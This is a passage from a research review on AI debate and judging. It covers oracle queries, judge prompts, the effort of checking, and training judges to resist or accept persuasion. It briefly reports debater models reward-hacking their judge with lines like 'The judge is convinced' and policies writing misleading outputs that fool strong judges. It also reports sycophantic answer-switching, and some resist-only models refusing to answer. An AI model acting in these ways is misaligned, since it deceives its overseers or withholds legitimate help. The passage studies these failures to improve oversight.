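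Critics and judges also invented faults. On the code problems, critics objected to a right answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases. On the puzzles they did so in less than 2%, perhaps because a false rule is easier to expose when there are several examples to check it against. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a step that updated a variable, and so found an error that did not exist. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. In another debate, the judge rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic supported. It claimed that the program overwrote the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that.

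These models traced programs in writing and did not run them. Running the program on the disputed input, where the judge can, removes this source of error.

The judge's instructions may have encouraged some of the invention. The judge had to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed all four instructions and ran the judgments again. The Qwen3.5 35B judge's score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 points in consultancy and by a similar amount when it judged alone, but hardly changed after debates.

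In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal blame the sceptical prompt for a large increase in false rejections without a matching drop in false acceptances. But false rejections cannot fully explain the judge's score in consultancy. With the sceptical prompt, it rejected right answers in only 3.5% of cases and accepted wrong ones in 16.0%. Even with no false rejections, it would have scored only about 73 points. The prompt must also have led it to accept more wrong programs, perhaps because it passed those for which it could not find a specific failing input.

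The effect also depended on the model. Removing the instructions lowered gpt-oss 20B's score after debates from 78.7 to 73.2 points, though part of the fall came from verdicts in a format that the researchers' program could not read. A demand for evidence, like any other sceptical prompt, therefore needs testing on the judge that will use it.

### A few answers from a trusted source

Checking can do harm even when the judge asks a neutral source. A 2026 experiment used debates about three invented continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had read a page-long description of a continent, and for each question about it, one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge had not read the description, but could ask another copy, the oracle, whether the text supported a statement. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

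The researcher had two models judge 318 debates several times, changing the number of permitted queries each time. The larger model also judged 39 debates with 20 queries. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

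The larger judge made mistakes about five times as often with two queries as with none. It made no mistakes with 20 queries, but that sample was only 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 5.3% would get through that many without a mistake about 12% of the time.

The researcher read the debates that each judge had got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these new mistakes. In the first, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle answered "no". For example, one judge asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text said it had paid and did not mention a dispute, so the best reply was "not addressed". The oracle's "no" made the honest debater look like a liar because of two unnecessary words. This kind of error accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new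 mistakes.

The second cause, which accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, was that the judge gave too much weight to true statements that did little to settle the question. It asked the oracle about such a statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better case. For example, one question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. The dishonest debater argued that the country had lost its supply of tin. Confirming that would settle little, because the honest debater argued that the shortage had forced the country to develop a valuable iron industry.

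Both causes involve giving one reply far too much weight. Without queries, the larger judge was right 98.1% of the time, which is odds of about 52 to one. Suppose that 90% of an honest debater's factual claims are true, and 70% of a dishonest one's. Confirming a single claim then multiplies the odds that the debater who made it is honest by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Refuting it divides those odds by three. Neither result is nearly enough to overturn odds of 52 to one, unless the whole case depends on that claim.

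Before each query, the judge could consider how a "yes" and a "no" would affect the verdict, and ask only if at least one of them would matter. It could also leave out details that do not affect the point, such as "without dispute". The experiment did not test either precaution. Its larger judge had almost nothing to gain from queries because it was nearly always right without them. Limited checking might help more when the dishonest side is more convincing.

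People face a similar risk. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which automatic fact-checks during a conversation could help people tell true from false, but incorrect fact-checks turned them away from accurate content.

Even an established test can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had models review the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems, and the review flagged faults in 646. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the official test required nine. A judge who trusted that test would have rejected a correct program.

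In mathematics, too, a true objection can fail to show that an answer is wrong. In trial debates on problems with a single final answer, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic who exposes such a step makes a true claim that the judge can check, but the answer is still right. The same objection would be decisive if the judge were grading the proof.

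### What a check costs people

Human judges have limited time and patience, so they may not check evidence even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the potential benefit. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online.

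Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation, in most cases a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake.

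The first study varied the size of the maze. The coloured line clearly reduced overreliance on the AI's wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Following the line through a small maze takes almost as much effort as solving it, whereas in a large maze the line saves a lot of searching. The line presumably saves some effort in a medium maze too, so people may only bother to follow it when the saving is substantial.

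People's overall accuracy on the large mazes also rose, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were right. The researchers had not planned this accuracy comparison in advance.

The second study replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which contained the same information but were much harder to follow. People who read the directions relied on wrong suggestions more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people who got no explanation.

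In the third study, the line made mistakes easier to see. For one group it stopped where it hit a wall, and for another it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-line group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people.

In the fourth study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent, because a larger reward makes checking more worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always leads to the right exit adds 10 cents to the expected reward in the first case and 0.2 cents in the second. At the study's basic pay of 20 cents a minute, those amounts are worth 30 seconds and less than one second of a participant's time.

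The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They gave up more for the coloured line in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for the line than for written directions. People apparently recognise which explanations save them work.

Explanations have often failed to protect people in other experiments, and these results may show why. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in those experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal. Forcing designs instead make it less convenient to accept advice without thinking.

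The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A debater defending a wrong answer would try to avoid mistakes as visible as a line drawn through a wall. The results therefore apply to debate only when the opponent finds the flaw and presents it in a form the judge can easily check, as the critic did with the tree of three points.

A judge also has to know what to look for. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which five people who could not program had to predict a piece of code's output. AI debaters or consultants argued for the possible answers, and the judges could check claims with a search engine. The judges made fewer than two searches per debate on average, and many were useless. For example, some judges searched for a variable's name without realising that the programmer had made it up.

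Instead, judges often looked for contradictions and evasive replies. This worked fairly well, with judges right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot, but the AI systems were poor liars. Judges were right even more often after consultancies (10 of 10 and 9 of 10), which suggests that the task did not test them hard. A more skilful debater could have invented rules for the programming language, and a judge who did not know what to search for would have had trouble showing that they were false. One reader of the account suggested asking both debaters what to search for. The judge would then only have to carry out a check, which is easier than designing one, and each debater would have a reason to name the check most likely to expose the other.

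## Training judges to hold right answers and give up wrong ones

Requiring evidence or giving a judge instructions helps only if the judge checks the evidence and follows the instructions. If the judge is a model, developers can instead train it on examples of arguments paired with the answers it should give after reading them.

The mix of training examples strongly affects what a model learns. If every example pairs a right first answer with a misleading argument, a model can avoid all mistakes in training by ignoring arguments, and it gets no examples of when to change its answer. If every first answer is wrong and every argument is sound, a model can succeed by always agreeing. With equal numbers of both kinds, either habit gets only half of the examples right, so the model has to learn to tell sound arguments from misleading ones.

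### How balanced training works

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced persuasion-balanced training. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, argue about trivia questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone, because the second would otherwise tend to copy the first. The models then alternated between persuading and listening. The persuader wrote separate replies that appealed to logic, to emotion and to its own credibility, and the listener wrote one agreeable reply and one stubborn one. Each reply began a new branch in a tree of possible conversations, and a branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

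A program then scored every reply:

score = (1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies directly below it.

Suppose a listener has given the right answer and the persuader disputes it. Holding firm scores 3 if two further replies follow and both are right. Giving way scores 0 if the branch ends there. The preference can reverse when the listener started out wrong. On the last turn, for example, adopting the persuader's right answer scores 1 and keeping the wrong one scores 0.

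The researchers paired replies to the same message that had different answers and different scores. Holding firm was the better reply in most pairs, so they discarded some of those to balance the two kinds. They first trained models to imitate the better replies, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. For a better reply *w* and a worse reply *l*, DPO minimizes

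loss = −ln σ(*β* [ln(*P*(*w*)/*P*₀(*w*)) − ln(*P*(*l*)/*P*₀(*l*))]).

Here *P* is the probability the model now assigns to a reply, *P*₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*). The constant *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69. With *β* = 1, it falls to about 0.22 if the model doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one.

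### Resist-only, accept-only and balanced training

For comparison, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained some models only to resist and others only to accept. They first tested the models on misinformation, with an opponent that argued for a false answer over several rounds. Averaged over four sets of questions, the opponent misled an untrained Llama 3.1 70B 60.8% of the time. Resist-only training cut this to 15.1% and balanced training cut it to 22.7%, while accept-only training raised it to 85.8%.

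Resist-only training looks best by that measure alone. The researchers then used a test in which someone argued against a right answer in half of the conversations and corrected a wrong answer in the other half. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Model and training | Right answer under attack | Wrong answer being corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
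| Mistral 7B, accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral 7B, resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Mistral 7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
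| Llama 3.1 70B, accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made all three models less accurate overall than no training, while balanced training made them more accurate and improved both Llama models on each half of the test. If we read the first column as one minus the loss rate, balanced training raised the 70B model's break-even accuracy from about 57% to 78%. It also raised *d*′, the measure of discrimination, from about 0.4 to 1.3. The first answers in this test came from conversations between the smaller models, so these figures may differ from the rates for a judge's own first answers.

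The 70B model kept fewer right answers after resist-only training than before it, even though the training was meant to make it hold firm. A second test, in which a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", suggests why. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after this challenge. The resist-only model's accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it started low because some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions. The balanced model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. In the two smaller models, balanced training lowered accuracy before any challenge, by 6.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 points in Mistral 7B.

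### What the balanced models learned

The researchers tried to predict from six features when a balanced Llama 3.1 8B would change its answer. Only the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the proposed one clearly mattered. Those two features predicted its decision 95.9% of the time, and how confident the other speaker sounded made no clear difference. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This is sensible for trivia, where a model may recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. It would help less in a debate about a text that only the debaters can see, because the judge's own knowledge is little help in deciding which answer is right.

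The 70B model improved on the "Are you sure?" challenge and the misinformation questions, though its training had included neither. The smaller models became easier to mislead on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Opponents misled Mistral 7B 31% of the time before balanced training and 55% after it. They misled Llama 3.1 8B 33% of the time before and 45% after, though its three runs varied widely. The researchers measured corrections only on conversations generated in the same way as the training data, so the gain in corrections might not extend to other kinds of argument.

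Balanced training also made the results of discussions depend less on which model spoke first. When a 70B model without this training discussed commonsense questions with an 8B model, their average final accuracy was 5.3 points lower if the larger model went first. After the larger model received balanced training, the difference was 0.8 points. The models were trying to agree on an answer, with no separate judge, and neither model was assigned to defend a wrong answer.

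### When resistance alone is enough

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with longer attempts at persuasion. Llama 3.1 8B answered a multiple-choice question, and a user then spent three turns arguing for the right answer if the model had been wrong, or for a plausible wrong answer if it had been right. The user appealed to evidence, logic, experts, authorities or emotion, or just repeated the claim.

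The table gives results for questions on academic and professional subjects and for questions about safe behaviour. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Questions and training | Right before | Loss rate | Correction rate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, none | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 63% |
| Knowledge, resist-only | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 43% |
| Knowledge, balanced | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% | 66% |
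| Safety, none | 72.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% | 24% |
| Safety, resist-only | 90.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Safety, balanced | 89.0% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 84% |

On the knowledge questions, resist-only training changed the acceptance threshold and almost nothing else. The model's *d*′ was about 0.41 without training and 0.44 with it. Balanced training raised *d*′ modestly, to about 0.62, but the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers. Its final accuracy was 66%, only slightly better than the 62% it would have reached by always adopting the user's answer.

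On the safety questions, balanced training raised *d*′ from about −1.0 to 1.6, but resist-only training gave higher final accuracy. Both versions started with about 90% of their answers right. This was above the balanced version's break-even accuracy of 83%, so that version gave up more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by about 5 points. The resist-only version would do badly on harder safety questions because it corrected almost none of its mistakes.

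Tan and colleagues kept the test questions separate from the training questions, but the same persuasion techniques appeared in both. Their results therefore do not show whether the training would work against an unfamiliar kind of argument.

### Giving the model something to distinguish the cases

Training on both kinds of example is not enough if nothing in the training separates good reasons for switching from bad ones. Yang and Yeung (2026) showed this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Resist, Update, Reject*. They gave the model artificial problems in which a few clues of known reliability pointed to one of two answers, so they knew exactly how confident it should be. A source then named the other answer and stated its own accuracy.

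They first trained the model to resist bare pressure and to update whenever a source gave testimony, regardless of the source's reliability. Then they varied the weight of the updating examples. With no weight on updating, the model rejected a source 85% of the time when that source was right only half the time, but it never followed a reliable one. With the highest weight, it followed the reliable source 97% of the time but never rejected the useless one. At no weight in between did the model distinguish the two sources well. The untrained model had distinguished them better, scoring 67% and 52% on these two measures, so the training removed an ability it already had.

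The researchers then built training examples from the Bayesian rule given earlier, under which a judge should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the judge's own confidence. DPO on these examples raised the share of right decisions from 64% to 84%, while stating the rule in a prompt gave 72%. Training the judge to imitate right decisions, without comparing them with wrong ones, gave only 50%.

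This measure counts failures to switch as well as failures to hold, so stubbornness cannot explain the improvement. The trained model was slightly too cautious, usually switching only when the source was about 10 points more reliable than the rule requires. After training on reliability written as decimals, it was right 81% of the time when reliability was given as a percentage, but only 43% of the time when it was given in phrases such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases".

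The training also made it easier for a dishonest source to mislead the model. When an independent audit gave one figure for a source's accuracy and the source claimed another, the trained model decided in line with the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained one. A debater could exploit this by claiming to be reliable. The rule concerns only how far to trust a source, so it would not help a debate judge weigh the content of an argument.

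Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, separated pressure from evidence in another way. For each question, they wrote two passages of evidence supporting opposite conclusions and recorded a model's answer to each without pressure. They then added a user who claimed authority and insisted on one conclusion. The reward was highest when the model gave the same answer as it had given to that evidence without the user. A model that never changed its answer would fail, because the answer has to change when the evidence does.

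On factual questions, this training reduced the effect of stronger pressure on Mistral 7B's answers from 0.049 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between its answers when given opposing evidence rose from 0.29 to 0.38. Across models, the training also reduced the effect of a suggested wrong answer by up to 17 points, though it included no suggestions of that form. Mohsin and colleagues measured whether models followed evidence, not whether they corrected wrong first answers. Because the reward favours following whichever passage the model receives, it might also make a judge easier to mislead with one-sided evidence.

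### The Bayesian truth serum

All of these methods need either known answers or specially constructed evidence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward that needs neither. The reward comes from the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 to score survey answers that nobody can check. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

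In place of survey respondents, the researchers used 64 responses from one model to the same true-or-false question, which also contained a user's opinion. Let *s* be the share of responses that gave a particular answer, *g* the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, and *y* one response's own prediction. The reward for a response that gave this answer is

ln(*s*/*g*) + *s* ln(*y*/*s*) + (1 − *s*) ln[(1 − *y*)/(1 − *s*)].

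The first term rewards an answer that is more common than predicted, and the other two reward an accurate prediction. Suppose the user says "true", 40 of the 64 responses say "false", and every response predicted an even split. The first term is ln(0.625/0.5), or 0.22, for "false" and ln(0.375/0.5), or −0.29, for "true". The prediction terms add −0.03 to both. Training then makes "false" more likely without checking the right answer.

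A response that sincerely favours "false" should predict that answer to be more common than the whole group does, because responses that favour "true" will predict fewer "false" answers. An answer copied from the user should be no more common than predicted, because the user's opinion was available to every response. The argument depends on fairly accurate predictions. If 40 of the 64 responses had copied the user's "true" while all 64 predicted an even split, the copied answer would have earned the reward. Once the predictions for "true" rise to match its actual share, the first term for "true" falls to zero. The researchers therefore expected a temporary rise in sycophancy, which occurred in four of their five experiments with versions of this reward.

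SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, went from changing 23% of its answers when the user's opinion was present to changing 4%. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the opinion present and fell by 2 points without it, though that drop could be chance. The test had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once.

The result did not carry over reliably to the other four base models. On the same questions, three showed no clear improvement. The fourth, Phi-3, eventually gave the same answer with and without the opinion because it had begun to give one answer to everything, so the researchers had to pick an earlier version by hand. In five-turn conversations, all five models held out longer on average before changing their answers, and the increase was clear for three of them, but training had included conversations of the same kind.

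Where examples with known answers existed, training on them worked at least as well. It cut SmolLM3's rate of changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. Another method, which tuned only a few of the model's components, cut the rate to 3% but lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points when the researchers changed the prompt format.

Mytsyk and colleagues counted changes in both directions together, so the study gives no separate loss and correction rates. They also point out that the reward favours whatever the model already believes, so it would preserve the model's errors. The users in these experiments offered opinions and objections, so the results are weak evidence of how a judge trained this way would respond to a sound argument against a wrong answer.

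### Training a judge against its opponents

A judge trained on a fixed set of arguments may still fail against a debater that keeps learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the debaters trained on its verdicts. Debaters that spoke unopposed learned tricks such as impersonation and remarks like "The judge is convinced". *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained to please a judge learned to write misleading outputs that also fooled strong judges such as GPT-4.1. The paper leaves training judges against such outputs to future work.

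Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a judge and a writer in turn. One model solved school mathematics problems. The writer, a second model, either rewrote the solution clearly or, in its deceptive role, received the right answer and argued for a wrong one. The judge, a much smaller model, learned to predict whether each argument led to the right answer. The writer then trained to convince the updated judge, and in each new round the judge also trained on arguments from earlier rounds.

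This judge cannot succeed by simply rejecting arguments, because its training penalizes it for rejecting right answers as well as for accepting wrong ones. The deceptive writer needed more training in the second round to find convincing false arguments, which suggests the judge had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee ran only two rounds and did not report how often the judge accepted right and wrong arguments. The judge also gave no first answer of its own, so the experiment has no loss or correction rate.

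Other developers have trained judges to imitate human verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, using human judges' verdicts and confidence as the targets. Roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong, so the model could also learn people's mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges fine-tuned on human preferences gave more robust verdicts, but one became worse, which the paper attributes to biases in the training data.

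Newer models may need less of this training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to hard science questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with no special training for the task, as the judge. Haiku rejected 93.9% of the wrong answers, and 90.9% when Sonnet knew that the judge was a smaller model and had instructions to keep up a convincing defence. These figures alone don't show that Haiku can tell right answers from wrong ones, which also depends on how often it accepts right answers. Most of the training experiments used small or older models that were far less resistant, so training might help current models less.

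### Training people

Professional training seems to change how people respond to wrong advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians whether children described in real case notes should have an autism evaluation. Eleven had completed their medical training and ten had not. Each judged two cases alone and two with an AI tool that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis.

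| Clinicians | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training not complete | 13 of 20 right | 11 of 16 right | 0 of 4 right |
| Training complete | 15 of 22 right | 9 of 16 right | 4 of 6 right |

The trainees did well only when the tool was right, while the qualified clinicians did about as well either way. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = .031), but it depends on ten decisions made with wrong advice. Six of those decisions, only two of which were right, concerned a child whose notes still stated the correct diagnosis, which the researchers had meant to remove.

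Qualified clinicians were right slightly less often with correct advice than with none, though the drop could easily be due to chance. Leroy and colleagues suggest that experience protects people from wrong advice but can also make them too reluctant to accept good advice. Such reluctance would resemble the effect of resist-only training. No participant recorded a diagnosis before seeing the tool's suggestion, so the study cannot show how often the advice led people to abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one.

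The clinicians' training was medical, and none of them had any formal education in AI. They may have resisted wrong suggestions because they knew more about autism, not because they had learned how to handle advice. Leroy and colleagues also cite research on wound diagnosis, in which certified training and a physician's experience reduced but did not eliminate agreement with wrong AI recommendations. They recommend that medical students practise with AI tools under supervision and reflect on when to rely on them. Their own experiment did not test this kind of training, and participants received no feedback on whether the tool was right.

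Practice with deliberately wrong advice could teach people what a tool's mistakes look like, but if all the advice were wrong, people could succeed by rejecting everything. Sessions would need to mix right and wrong advice, with feedback after each case and a later test on new cases to measure loss and correction rates. The mammogram experiment instead opened with ten correct suggestions to build trust.

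There is even less evidence on training human debate judges. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues compared trained judges with untrained ones. The judges in the COVID-19 debates had some practice beforehand, but the researchers had also selected the more careful ones, so the effect of practice alone is unknown.
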